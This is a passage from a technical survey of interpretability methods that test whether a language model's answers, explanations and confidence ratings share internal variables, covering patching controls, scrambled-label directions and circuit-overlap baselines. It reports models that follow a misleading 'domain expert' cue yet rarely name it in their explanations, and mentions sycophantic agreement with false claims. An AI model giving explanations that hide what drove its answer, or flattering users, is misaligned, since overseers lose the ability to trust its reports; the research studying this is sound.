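These results can show that a concept in the explanation affected the answer, but not that the same internal variable led the model to mention the concept, which a shared mechanism also requires. A model could write "this article is about financial markets" just by reading the article again, and the explanation would still pass the test if the model had also used that concept to classify the article. To test whether the same variable led to the mention, researchers would have to remove the concept while the model writes its explanation, keep the printed answer fixed, and see whether the model stops mentioning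 the concept.

### Features shared by direct answers and written reasoning

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed many concepts at once. They compared a model's direct answer to a question with its answer after writing out its reasoning, using only questions where the two answers agreed. They described the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are called features, and many of them correspond to recognisable concepts.

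The researchers recorded which features were active just before each answer. They then removed the features common to both runs from the direct run and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

Δp = p(answer) − p(answer after removal)

They did this with five models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on four sets of reasoning questions. Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of random features that were active in only one run had almost none, even when both removals changed the activation by the same amount. The shared features had a similarly large effect on the answer that followed written reasoning.

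The overlap between the two sets of features predicted this effect poorly. Examples with above-median similarity between the runs had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with a base rate of 50%. This is a reason for caution when comparing activations, but it doesn't apply directly to Guo and colleagues' correlation, which compares the effects of interventions.

Removing the strongest features in the direct run, shared or not, had only a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones. The shared features may therefore matter largely because they are strong. The experiment also compares two answers rather than an answer and the reasoning text. Some shared features that affected the answer matched nothing in the written reasoning, so a model can use a concept in both runs without mentioning it.

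### How the layer can change the verdict

The effect of removing shared features also depended on the layer. Wang and colleagues found that it usually peaked in the middle or later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δp differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so researchers who chose adjacent layers could reach very different conclusions.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (*Schrödinger's CoT*, 2026) found a clearer case in gpt-oss-20b, which writes out reasoning before it answers. They gave it sums such as 111 + 435 and standardised its working. After "111 + 400 = 511", the next step would normally be "511 + 30 = 541". They changed the 511 at the start of that step to 611 and checked whether the model then wrote 641, which follows from the edit, or 541, the original result.

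When the number in the text was edited, the model followed the edit in only 21.1% of cases at this step, which suggests that the written number had little effect on the next one. But patching the edited number's activation into a single layer between layers 5 and 19 mostly made the model follow the edit. Patching earlier or later layers mostly left the original result in place.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the early layers detect the inconsistency and that the network then directs its attention away from the edited number. To test this, they edited the text again but forced the model to use attention patterns from unedited sums. The model then followed the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% when the patterns came from other edited sums. Fixing the attention pattern was not enough to produce the increase, so the edit itself had changed how the model used its written working.

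Simple arithmetic may be an unusual case, because the model can easily compute the right result another way, but the same problem could affect an experiment on an answer and its explanation. A patch that makes the hint inconsistent with the rest of the prompt might cause the network to stop using the hint when it answers but not when it explains. The two outputs would then seem to have separate causes, even if both depend on the hint in the same way without the patch. Repeating the patches at many layers, both with attention free to change and with it fixed to its ordinary pattern, would help detect this.

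## Controls for effects that any intervention would cause

Replacing an activation disturbs the network, and this disturbance alone can change an explanation, whatever variable the researcher meant to test. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh tried to separate this general effect from the effect of a particular variable. The experiments tested whether a model that gave an answer because of a misleading cue uses the cue again when it explains that answer.

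### From presence to use

Eftekharizadeh distinguishes four claims that researchers often run together:

present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used

Suppose the variable is which option a cue named. It is present if a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can read it. It is attributed if a few components account for most of the cue's measured effect, and perturbable if patching the activations that encode it changes the explanation. A model could meet all three criteria even if its explanations do not depend on which option the cue named. Early layers will encode the cue's words because they are in the prompt, whether or not later layers use them. Some components matter for any fluent text, and patching in any foreign activation can disturb the output.

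The remedy is to subtract the effect of a matched control:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0)

Δ is the size of the effect on the output. I_C is an intervention on the variable C, and I_0 is an intervention of the same kind that carries no information about C. No I_0 can match I_C in every other respect, so the researcher also has to measure the remaining differences.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar test for interpretability methods. Researchers run a method on a network with random weights, or on shuffled labels, and see how often it gives an equally good result. Testing on a random network can expose a method that finds structure everywhere, but it can't show which variable a trained network uses. Showing that requires a control that leaves the trained network intact and removes only the information about the variable.

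### A cue with a known effect

The experiments used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each prompt began with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline of about 22%. Eftekharizadeh later added a smaller fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B.

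| Model | Cue's effect on the answer (points) | Explanations that named the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.4% |

An explanation can depend on a cue without mentioning it, so the models' silence does not show whether they used the cue again.

To find out, Eftekharizadeh gave each model the question, the cue and the answer X, followed by "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The answer in the prompt was X in every run, even if the model had originally chosen something else, so an intervention could change only the explanation. A paired prompt was identical except that the expert named another wrong option, X′. The main measurement was the change in the model's probabilities for the first token of the explanation:

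Δ = (shift caused by the intervention) / (shift caused by changing the cue from X to X′)

Δ measures only movement toward the X′ probabilities. It is 0 if the intervention has no effect and 1 if the intervention moves the probabilities as far as changing the cue would.

In this comparison, the printed answer stays at X, so changing the cue to X′ also makes the expert disagree with the answer. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish an explanation that depends on which option the expert named from one that depends only on whether the expert agreed.

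### Components that matter for any text

Component attribution ranks parts of the network by how much of the cue's effect each one carries. In an early test with a more explicit cue, the top 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kind from the same layers. For the explanation, the top 24 recovered 2.42 times as much as random components, which looks almost as good.

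The second result did not hold up on a separate set of questions. The ratio there was 1.85 and the effect was 0.57 times its spread, while Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that both figures be at least 2. Changing the cue barely altered the start of the explanation, so components that matter for text in general could easily dominate the ranking. The control matched the random components to the top ones only by layer and kind, and ideally would also have matched them by general importance.

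Even the result for the answer nearly disappeared when the score covered the whole sequence instead of one position. The ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect. Attribution can therefore miss a concentrated pathway as well as suggest one that isn't there.

### Donors with different cues

Patching can also copy activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. In Qwen3-1.7B, this shifted the explanation by 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue. The shift could mean that the explanation reused the stored cue.

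The donor identity contrast checks this by repeating the patch with a donor whose cue names X′. The two measurements give a generic part and a cue-specific part:

generic part = (effect of X′ donor + effect of X donor) / 2

cue-specific part = (effect of X′ donor − effect of X donor) / 2

The X′ donor moved the explanation by 0.189. The generic part of this effect was therefore about 0.19 and the cue-specific part about −0.003, so the effect barely depended on which option the donor's cue named.

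The effect came from a mistake in the patching. The prompts had different lengths, so matching activations by position number put activations from the cue's words onto words in the question. Eftekharizadeh then replaced the cue in one prompt with a neutral phrase of the same length, saying that the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". On 40 questions, the difference between the two donors was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. The generic part also shrank to −0.0051 and could have been zero. A cue-specific part of about 2% of the natural effect is still possible.

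Another donor prompt had the expert recommend option (Z), which did not exist. With this prompt, the generic part was −0.0534, about ten times as large as with the neutral phrase, while the cue-specific part was only 0.0012. An odd sentence in the donor run was enough to change the explanation in a way unrelated to X or X′.

The same reasoning applies to the correlation of 0.89 that Guo and colleagues measured. Patching between two questions with the same label would show how much of that correlation comes from disruption alone.

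### Directions fitted to scrambled labels

The most targeted test looked for a direction that encodes which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh modelled the activation for question i and cue c as:

h(i, c) = effect of question i + effect of option c + noise

Subtracting the activation under cue X from the activation under X′ cancels the effect of the question and leaves the difference between the effects of the two options. Fitting these differences across many questions gives a direction v for each pair of options. On held-out questions, the fitted effects predicted the differences with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97 in all four models.

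The cue was therefore present in the activations, but its presence is a poor guide to its influence. R² was 0.941 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.955 in Llama-3.2-3B, although the cue affected the smaller model's answers less than half as much as the larger model's.

To test whether the explanation depended on the direction v, Eftekharizadeh edited the activation at the last token before the answer, which can affect later tokens through attention. One edit erased the component along v, and the other replaced it with its value when the cue named X′. The controls were random directions drawn to match the overall pattern of variation in the activations, and directions fitted by the same procedure after the option labels had been scrambled separately for each question.

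The table shows the results of erasing each direction in Llama-3.2-3B, with three random draws of each control. Edit size is relative to the edit along the true direction.

| Direction erased | Effect (Δ) | Typical edit size |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true labels | 0.0028 | 1 |
| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.0018, 0.0022, 0.0017 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Random, with matched geometry | −0.0010, −0.0003, −0.0007 | about 1.9 |

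The true direction's effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, but it was clearly above zero and clearly larger than the effect of any random direction. With random directions as the only control, this result would have counted as a success. But the scrambled directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the true direction's effect. The direction therefore failed the decision rule, which required the upper limit for this share to be below 50%.

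Plain subtraction gave a slightly more favourable result. The true direction's effect exceeded that of the scrambled ones by about 0.001, and the difference was reliably above zero in two of the three draws. Some of the effect may therefore have been specific to the cue, though most of it was not.

A random direction is a weak control because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is almost perpendicular to any direction of interest. If a direction has a larger effect than a random one, the effect does not come from just any disturbance, but other meaningful directions might do equally well. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows this with steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to push its output one way. In a Qwen model, the effect was 0.544 for the intended task's direction, 0.175 for a random direction of the same length,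 and 0.665 for a different task's direction. In a Llama model, it was 0.824 for the intended task's direction and −0.028 for another task's. The intended direction had a larger effect than the random one in both models, but the effect was specific to the task only in Llama.

### What scrambling leaves behind

Scrambled labels are a stricter control than random directions, but the directions they produce can still resemble the one from the true labels. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used both controls to test a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' false claims. The direction had a larger effect than all 320 random directions, but a smaller effect than 4 of the 320 directions from scrambled labels, which was enough for it to fail the test.

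About a quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the true direction. The four that had a larger effect than the true direction all had cosines above 0.8. Even directions with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73% of the true direction's effect.

The same problem probably affects the result for Llama-3.2-3B. A scrambled direction is still a weighted sum of the original activation differences, and about 95% of the variation in those differences comes from at most seven options. Scrambled directions should therefore lie mostly in the same six-dimensional space as the true one. If they were spread evenly over that space, their cosine with the true direction would typically be about 1/√6, or 0.4, in magnitude. The sign would not matter, because erasing v has the same effect as erasing −v.

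The scrambled directions may therefore have kept some information about options in general but lost the information about which option the cue named. Their success is still evidence against an effect that depends on the particular pair X and X′, but weaker evidence that the cue isn't used at all. The cosines between the true and scrambled directions would help settle this.

Some steering directions pass these controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average steering effect of 0.124 across 109 settings, while norm-matched, scrambled-label and disruption-matched controls all had effects close to zero. Luo and colleagues found that a direction for switching from English to French passed every control in both models they tested.

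### Edit size and the model that passed

Every direction in these experiments had length 1, but that does not make the edits equal. Erasing v removes as much of the activation h as lies along v:

size of edit = |h · v|

Erasing different directions can change h by different amounts. If h is (10, 1), erasing the direction (1, 0) removes 10 and erasing (0, 1) removes 1. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured how much each intervention removed. In Llama-3.2-3B, the true and scrambled directions removed similar amounts, so edit size does not explain the scrambled directions' success. In Qwen3-8B, the scrambled directions removed 1.5 to 1.7 times as much as the true one and the random directions more than 3 times as much, so their larger effects are hard to interpret. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the true direction had no measurable effect.

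Llama-3.2-1B was the only model to meet the criterion, and only when the edit replaced the value along the direction. The effect was 0.00047, with an interval from 0.00020 to 0.00075. In all three draws, scrambled directions reproduced 16% to 23% of that effect and random directions 1% to 4%.

However, the edit along the true direction was almost 3 times as large as the edits along the scrambled directions and about 12 times as large as those along the random ones. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, edits of equal size would have given the scrambled directions roughly 40% to 65% of the true direction's effect, a range that includes the 50% threshold. The effect might also have come from the expert's disagreement with the printed answer, and it was only about 0.05% as large as the effect of changing the cue. Eftekharizadeh recorded a pass but didn't treat it as good evidence of causal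 use, which seems right.

A researcher can avoid unequal edits by adjusting the strength of each one in advance. Luo and colleagues scaled the directions so that each changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. This is better than giving the directions equal lengths, because a network may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

### Why a failed test does not show absence

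Passing a control is necessary but not sufficient for a claim of causal use, as Llama-3.2-1B illustrates. Failing one means only that the experiment did not establish use by the route it tested, so Eftekharizadeh does not conclude that the explanations ignored the cue.

Many other routes remain possible. The direction edits changed one direction at one position, so they would miss a variable that the network stores across several positions or in a nonlinear form. The cue also stayed in the prompt, so after an edit near the answer, the model could still read the expert's sentence when it began the explanation. The study used the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, to avoid choosing a layer because an intervention happened to work there. This was layer 2 or 3, close to the cue's words and perhaps far from where the network would use them.

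The four models were also small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and were not specially trained to explain themselves. Larger models, or models trained like those of Guo and colleagues, might behave differently. The main tests used only one type of cue, a sentence naming an option. A bias learned in training might be spread over many components, with no particular words in the prompt to trace it to.

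Llama-3.2-1B did not follow the cue on 1,005 of the 2,116 questions. On those, the prompt would have it justify an answer it had not given, so there may be no decision for the explanation to draw on.

### A checklist for claims of sharing

These controls suggest a checklist for any claim that two outputs share an internal variable:

1. Name the variable, and change it without changing anything else that could explain the result.
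2. Measure the effect on both outputs, keeping the printed answer fixed while measuring the report.
3. Compare donors that differ in the variable with donors that have the same value.
4. If the intervention uses a fitted direction, fit another to scrambled labels and report the cosine between them.
5. Measure the size of every edit, and make the sizes equal where possible.
6. Check that the test can detect an effect already known to exist.
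7. Choose the site, strength and threshold before seeing the final results.
8. Report a failure as "not established" for the route tested.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) report a positive result that meets several of these requirements. They showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to rate its confidence on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They argue that the model evaluates the answer before anyone asks for a rating, and stores that evaluation at the line break after the answer.

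The donor control is good. Replacing the activation at the line break with one from a question with the opposite confidence level moved the rating towards the donor's, and did so more than swaps between questions with the same level. The donors also closely matched the recipients in length. This comparison rules out the possibility that any foreign activation would have the same effect, but it does not fully isolate confidence, because a question's difficulty may vary with it.

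The evidence on edit size is more mixed. Kumaran and colleagues checked whether steering, patching and ablation changed activations more than they naturally vary between questions. Most edits stayed within the normal range, but stronger steering did not. Its edited activations had cosine similarities of 0.992 to 0.994 with the originals, while 90% of natural pairs fell between 0.998 and 1.000. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because weaker steering also worked and equally large edits one token later had no effect.

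This comparison did not cover the swaps. A donor with the opposite confidence level may differ more from the recipient than one with the same level, and a larger disturbance could push both high and low ratings towards the middle, which would look like confidence transferring in both directions. Steering is less open to this objection because opposite edits moved ratings in opposite directions on the same mix of questions. However, its controls were other positions in the prompt, so it would be useful to add a control that steers along a direction fitted to scrambled confidence ratings.

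The result supports a causal link between an internal variable and the report, but it does not meet the requirement to measure both outputs. The answer was already in the prompt, so intervening at the line break could not have changed it.

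## Comparing the circuits behind two outputs

Patching usually tests one site or one variable at a time. A researcher can also look for the whole circuit behind the answer, do the same for the report, and compare the two. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for most of a behaviour.

### Finding and comparing circuits

To find a circuit, a researcher needs pairs of prompts that produce different outputs. Attribution patching then estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference. The researcher adds connections to the circuit in order of importance until the circuit alone behaves like the whole network. The usual test is called faithfulness:

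faithfulness = (logit difference from the circuit alone) / (logit difference from the whole network)

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) built each circuit by starting with the 100 highest-ranked connections and adding 20 at a time until faithfulness was between 99% and 101%. The resulting circuits had 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total.

Two scores measure how much circuits A and B overlap:

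intersection over union (IoU) = (number in both A and B) / (number in A or B)

intersection over minimum (IoM) = (number in both A and B) / (number in the smaller circuit)

IoU is also called the Jaccard index. IoU and IoM can differ widely for the same two circuits. Bertolazzi and colleagues found one circuit that a model used to spot errors in a written sum and another for errors in the final answer. The circuits had 245 and 53 connections, with 49 in common. The IoU is 49/249, or 0.20, and the IoM is 49/53, or 0.92. The scores differ because nearly all of the small circuit lies inside the large one, which has 196 other connections.

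Cross-ablation tests whether the overlap between two circuits matters by removing one output's circuit and measuring the damage to the other output. Removing a large part of a network may damage any output, so the researcher should also remove the circuit for an unrelated task and compare the damage. Backup components can hide a real dependence by compensating for the removed ones.

The reverse test keeps only one output's circuit and checks whether it can produce the other output. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (*Circuit Compositions*, 2024) did this with a small transformer trained to edit strings. Copying A B C D gives A B C D, while swapping the first and last letters gives D B C A. When they kept only the copying circuit and asked for a swap, its output probabilities scored 0.64 for similarity to the full model's, where 1 means identical. But on the tokens where copying and swapping give different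 results, the score was 0.01. The circuit was still copying, and most of its score came from letters that a swap leaves in place. An answer and a report may also share wording, so the test should use only the tokens that distinguish them.

The test should also run in both directions. The swapping circuit could copy, although the copying circuit could not swap.

### How much overlap chance gives

Two circuits with a and b components, drawn at random from a network with N components, share a × b / N components on average. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 234 components if we count each of its 208 attention heads and 26 feedforward blocks as one. The table shows the expected overlap between two random circuits with 24 components each.

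| How each circuit is drawn | Expected number shared | Approximate IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 24 from all 234 components | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 22 from the 26 blocks and 2 from the 208 heads | 18.6 | 0.63 |
| 24 from the 26 blocks | 22.2 | 0.86 |

An IoU of 0.6 would be remarkable if the circuits could include any component, but not if both consist mostly of feedforward blocks. A researcher therefore has to calculate the baseline separately for each type of component.

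IoM can also be high by chance when one circuit is large. If two circuits are drawn at random, their expected IoM is the larger circuit's share of the network, so a small circuit has an expected IoM of 0.5 with one that covers half the network.

Most pairs of circuits in Mondorf and colleagues' study had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30, which may not be much better than chance. Their largest circuit kept 39% of the model's activations. Two random circuits of that size would have an IoU of 0.24, and smaller ones would have less. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a string had higher IoUs, from 0.36 to 0.42, but they were worse than most other circuits at performing each other's tasks.

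### Models that add correctly but check by matching digits

Bertolazzi and colleagues used circuits to study a case where models' ability to perform an action doesn't match their ability to judge it. They gave four small models word problems with written solutions, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and asked whether each solution was valid. All four could complete the equations with 100% accuracy.

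In some solutions, either the sum or the final answer was wrong. In others, the same wrong number appeared in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The researchers call this a consistent error. A model got credit only if it rejected the wrong solution and accepted a matching correct one.

| Model | Error in the sum only | Consistent error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.53% | 12.39% |
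| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 98.99% | 3.37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.67% | 12.27% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.51% | 40.98% |

A model that recalculated 5 + 8 would catch consistent errors as easily as the others. These models seem to mostly check whether the two written numbers match. The mathematics model was the best at catching single errors and the worst at consistent ones, which suggests it relied on matching the most.

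The researchers traced this check to attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which they named consistency heads. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one such head in layer 12 of 28 attends strongly from a digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum when the two digits match, and weakly when they differ. To test these heads, the researchers gave the model a consistent error but patched in six heads' attention patterns from a prompt where only the sum was wrong. The model then detected many more of the errors, while patching six random heads did not have this effect. However, the researchers multiplied the patched patterns by 3.1, and by up to 3.4 in other models, so the heads may have had a stronger effect than they would on a real prompt.

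Most of the checking circuit is in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer, while most of the adding circuit is in the higher layers. Probes on Qwen-2.5-1.5B could read the correct sum only from the higher layers, after the check had taken place. Information cannot travel back down the layers within a forward pass, so the check cannot use the sum. Phi-3-Mini was the only model in which probes did well in the middle layers, and it was also the best at detecting consistent errors. This fits the explanation, although four models are too few to establish a pattern.

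The most direct evidence comes from moving the late result to an early layer. Qwen reads "16" as two tokens, "1" and "6". At the "1", where it predicts the next digit, its activations encode the correct sum by layer 22. The researchers added this layer-22 activation to layer 1 at the "6". Accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall much. The model could evidently use the correct sum to judge a solution once the sum was available early enough. A useful further control would add an activation from a different sum, which should make the model reject correct solutions.

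The model's calculation and its verdict agree on most ordinary problems, even though the calculation depends on the correct sum and the verdict depends on whether two written numbers match. Checking for a match is a shortcut that works whenever a mistake appears in only one place.

This conclusion rests on the layers, the probes and the patching, not on an overlap score. The IoM of 0.92 compares two circuits for checking. An overlap score between the adding and checking circuits would not mean much, because the researchers counted connections separately at each token position. They found the adding circuit with prompts that stopped at the equals sign, but most of the checking circuit is at the final answer, which those prompts did not contain. The two circuits would therefore barely overlap even if they used the same heads. The paper also reports no cross-ablation between them.

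### Whether larger models have the same gap

Bertolazzi and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models, and it isn't safe to assume they do. The models they studied have at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 are far better at mathematics. A model can also avoid the problem by writing out its calculation before giving a verdict, because the correct sum is then in the text and available even to the lowest layers.

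Later work shows that a model's activations can contain the information needed to detect its arithmetic errors. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on activations from three-digit addition. The probes could decode both the answer the model was going to give and the correct answer, even when the two differed. Detectors built on this idea predicted whether the model was right with over 90% accuracy. But a probe can combine two pieces of information that the model never compares, so this result does not show that the model could report its own errors.

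### Early evidence that tasks reuse components

High overlap between two circuits could mean that the network solves both tasks the same way. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, made an early case for this using GPT-2 Medium. In one task, the model had to complete sentences, like the earlier one about Mary and John, with the name that is not repeated. In the other, it read a list of coloured objects and had to name the colour of one of them.

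Both tasks require the model to choose a word from earlier in the text and copy it. In both circuits, some heads detect a repeated word and others, called mover heads, copy the answer. Between these steps, the names circuit uses "inhibition heads" to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the colours circuit uses other heads to direct them towards the object in the question. The two circuits contain 32 different heads in total, and 25 of these are in both, an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.78. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random circuits of this size would share about two.

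The inhibition heads were active on the colour task but sent no useful signal, and the model was right only 49.6% of the time. The researchers predicted that correcting this signal would help if the two tasks used the same copying mechanism. They intervened on the three inhibition heads and another head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, forcing all four to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as they do to the wrong name in the other task. This is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% figure, because it shows that the shared heads interact in the same way in both tasks.

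Merullo and colleagues suggest that the inhibition heads may fail on the colour task because they act before the model has identified the object the question is about. If so, the problem resembles the one in arithmetic checking, where the model also computes the sum too late.

Circuits for less similar tasks overlapped less. The circuit for choosing a plausible end year for a war shared 17% of its components with the name circuit and 22% with the colour circuit. The circuit for recalling capital cities shared 25% with each.

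The overlap between the name and colour tasks shrank in larger models. The tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet several of the important heads in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads on both tasks. A larger network may have many heads that do the same job, so two outputs can have little overlap even if they come from the same kind of computation. Low overlap is better evidence that they do not depend on the same copy of a variable.

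### When unrelated tasks share most of a circuit

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether high overlap is specific to related tasks. They found circuits in five models with up to 4 billion parameters for six tasks, including two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task and school science questions. They did this once with attention heads and whole feedforward blocks as the components, and once with individual neurons inside the blocks.

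When circuits were made of whole components and found with one form of attribution patching, the circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma 2 models had a Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1.00. The circuits for logic and for names were identical, though the tasks have little in common. Much of this overlap was close to inevitable, because feedforward blocks made up over 90% of these circuits, and the earlier calculation gave a Jaccard index of 0.63 for random circuits of that kind.

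The types of component do not explain all of the overlap in other models. In Llama-3.2-3B, heads made up about two thirds of a typical circuit, and two tasks shared about 30 components on average, compared with about 16 expected by chance under the same calculation. Some components therefore seem to matter for almost everything the model does. Seventeen components were in all six of this model's circuits: 14 feedforward blocks and three heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the beginning of the text, whatever the task.

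Cross-ablation supported the same conclusion. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second attribution method, the difference was 5.4 points. Addition was a partial exception. The components found only in its circuit accounted for 95% of its accuracy, but the other tasks lost about 25% of their accuracy when those components were removed.

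The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task. Circuits found by two methods for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits found by one method for different tasks had an index of 0.56. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher used the same method for both outputs and also has a score for an unrelated output as a baseline.

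Neurons gave almost the opposite result. The circuits for different tasks had a Jaccard index of at most 0.19, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark, which scored between 0.35 and 0.56. Removing a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons also varied between examples of the same task, and typically only about 4% of the important neurons for one example belonged to the task's circuit. If two addition problems can depend on mostly different neurons, finding that an answer and a report depend on different neurons is weak evidence that their mechanisms are separate.

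Comparing circuits by whole components can overstate how much two outputs share. As with patches of whole activations, an answer and a report can depend on different variables in the same component, so a researcher still has to patch a particular variable inside it.

### A shared answer step

Two outputs can also share components only because they end in the same kind of word. For example, a network may use the same attention heads to turn a conclusion into "yes" or "no", whatever the question is.

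Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found a case where this explanation is hard to rule out. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C, and looked for attention heads through which the number of each letter affected the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then removed eight of these heads and tested the model on a different task, which was to read 16 reports about whether something was, for example, open or closed, and answer whether more of them supported one state than the other. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points. It fell by 0.8 points when they removed random heads from the same layers, and by 15.2 when they removed heads chosen using the reports.

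The heads might weigh evidence in both tasks, or they might just help write "yes" and "no". The researchers say their experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Another result suggests that the answer words matter a great deal. When the researchers kept the same letter strings as evidence but changed the pair of answer words, the method selected different heads. The heads chosen for "various" and "successful" had a Jaccard index of 0.61 with those chosen for "yes" and "no", but only 0.24 with those chosen for "cat" and "dog". All of these interventions were at the last position in the prompt, just before the model writes its answer, so they were especially likely to pick up heads that help write the answer words.

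Li and Subramani found a similar pattern. With their second attribution method, a multiple-choice task about coloured objects had a Jaccard index of 0.46 to 0.86 with the science questions, which were also multiple choice.

A shared answer format can make two circuits overlap, which matters for any study that asks a model for a yes-or-no answer and then for a yes-or-no report, such as whether a hint influenced it. To test for this, a researcher can have the model answer with a letter and report with "yes" or "no", then find a third circuit for an unrelated yes-or-no question. If the report's circuit overlaps more with the unrelated question's circuit than with the answer's, the format probably explains much of the overlap. The researcher can also swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" in half of the prompts. Components that carry the conclusion should then affect the judgement in the same way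 in both halves, while components that only favour the word "yes" should push it in opposite directions.

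## Whether stated confidence comes from the process that chose the answer

When a model answers "Paris" and then rates its confidence as "almost certain", the rating could come from the signal that made it choose Paris or from a later evaluation of the finished answer. Researchers who study human decisions have formal models of both possibilities, and recent experiments on language models draw on them.

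### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person judging whether something is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The person receives noisy evidence X_act, which is centred on d, and says "right" if X_act is above zero. Their confidence is the probability that this action, a, was correct, given the evidence X_conf that they have when they rate it:

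confidence = P(a = d | X_conf, a)

In a first-order model, X_conf and X_act are the same. If the noise has a variance of 1 and both directions are equally likely, then:

P(right | X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X))

The person says "right" with 73% confidence when X_act is 0.5, and "left" with the same confidence when it is −0.5. Their confidence can't fall below 50%, because any evidence that favoured the other direction would also have changed their choice.

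A postdecisional model computes confidence from the evidence behind the choice plus evidence that arrives afterward, so X_conf = X_act + X_new. Suppose X_act is 0.5 and the person answers "right", but X_new is then −1.5. The total is −1, which makes the probability that "right" is the correct answer only 12%, so the person is now 88% sure they made a mistake.

In a second-order model, X_act and X_conf are separate samples with their own noise and a correlation ρ. The person uses X_conf and the action to infer what X_act probably was. If ρ is 1 and the noise levels are equal, this reduces to the first-order model. Error detection works best when X_conf is accurate and only weakly correlated with X_act. To detect an error after committing to it, the person therefore needs information that did not go into the choice. Of the three models, only the first-order model lacks such information.

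Only the second-order model naturally treats the person's own action as evidence. In one simulation, confidence was about 70% even when X_conf favoured neither direction, because confidence also depended on how reliable the model's actions usually were. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found some support for this in people, who judged their accuracy better when they had information about their action.

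For a language model, the first-order signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a purely first-order model would have no basis for detecting its errors. This is slightly too strong when there are more than two possible answers. A model that gives four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% could choose the first and still conclude that it is probably wrong, but not that another option is better.

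### Steering, patching, ablation and swaps

A model might evaluate its answer only when a user asks for a rating, which Kumaran and colleagues call just-in-time computation. Or it might evaluate the answer automatically and store the result, which they call cached retrieval. In their prompt to Gemma 3 27B, the line break came before the request for a rating, so nothing computed at the line break can depend on the request. If an evaluation is present there, the model made it automatically.

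The researchers intervened at several positions in the prompt. The table shows which interventions changed the rating and, for those that did, the layers at which the effect began or was strongest.

| Position | Steering | Restoring after corruption | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Line break after the answer | Layers 21–25 | Partial, layer 25 | Partial, layer 25 |
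| Next token | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Colon before the rating | Layers 30–35 | Nearly complete, after layer 30 | Partial, after layer 30 |

The steering direction was the average activation on 25 answers with the highest ratings minus the average on 25 answers with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them.

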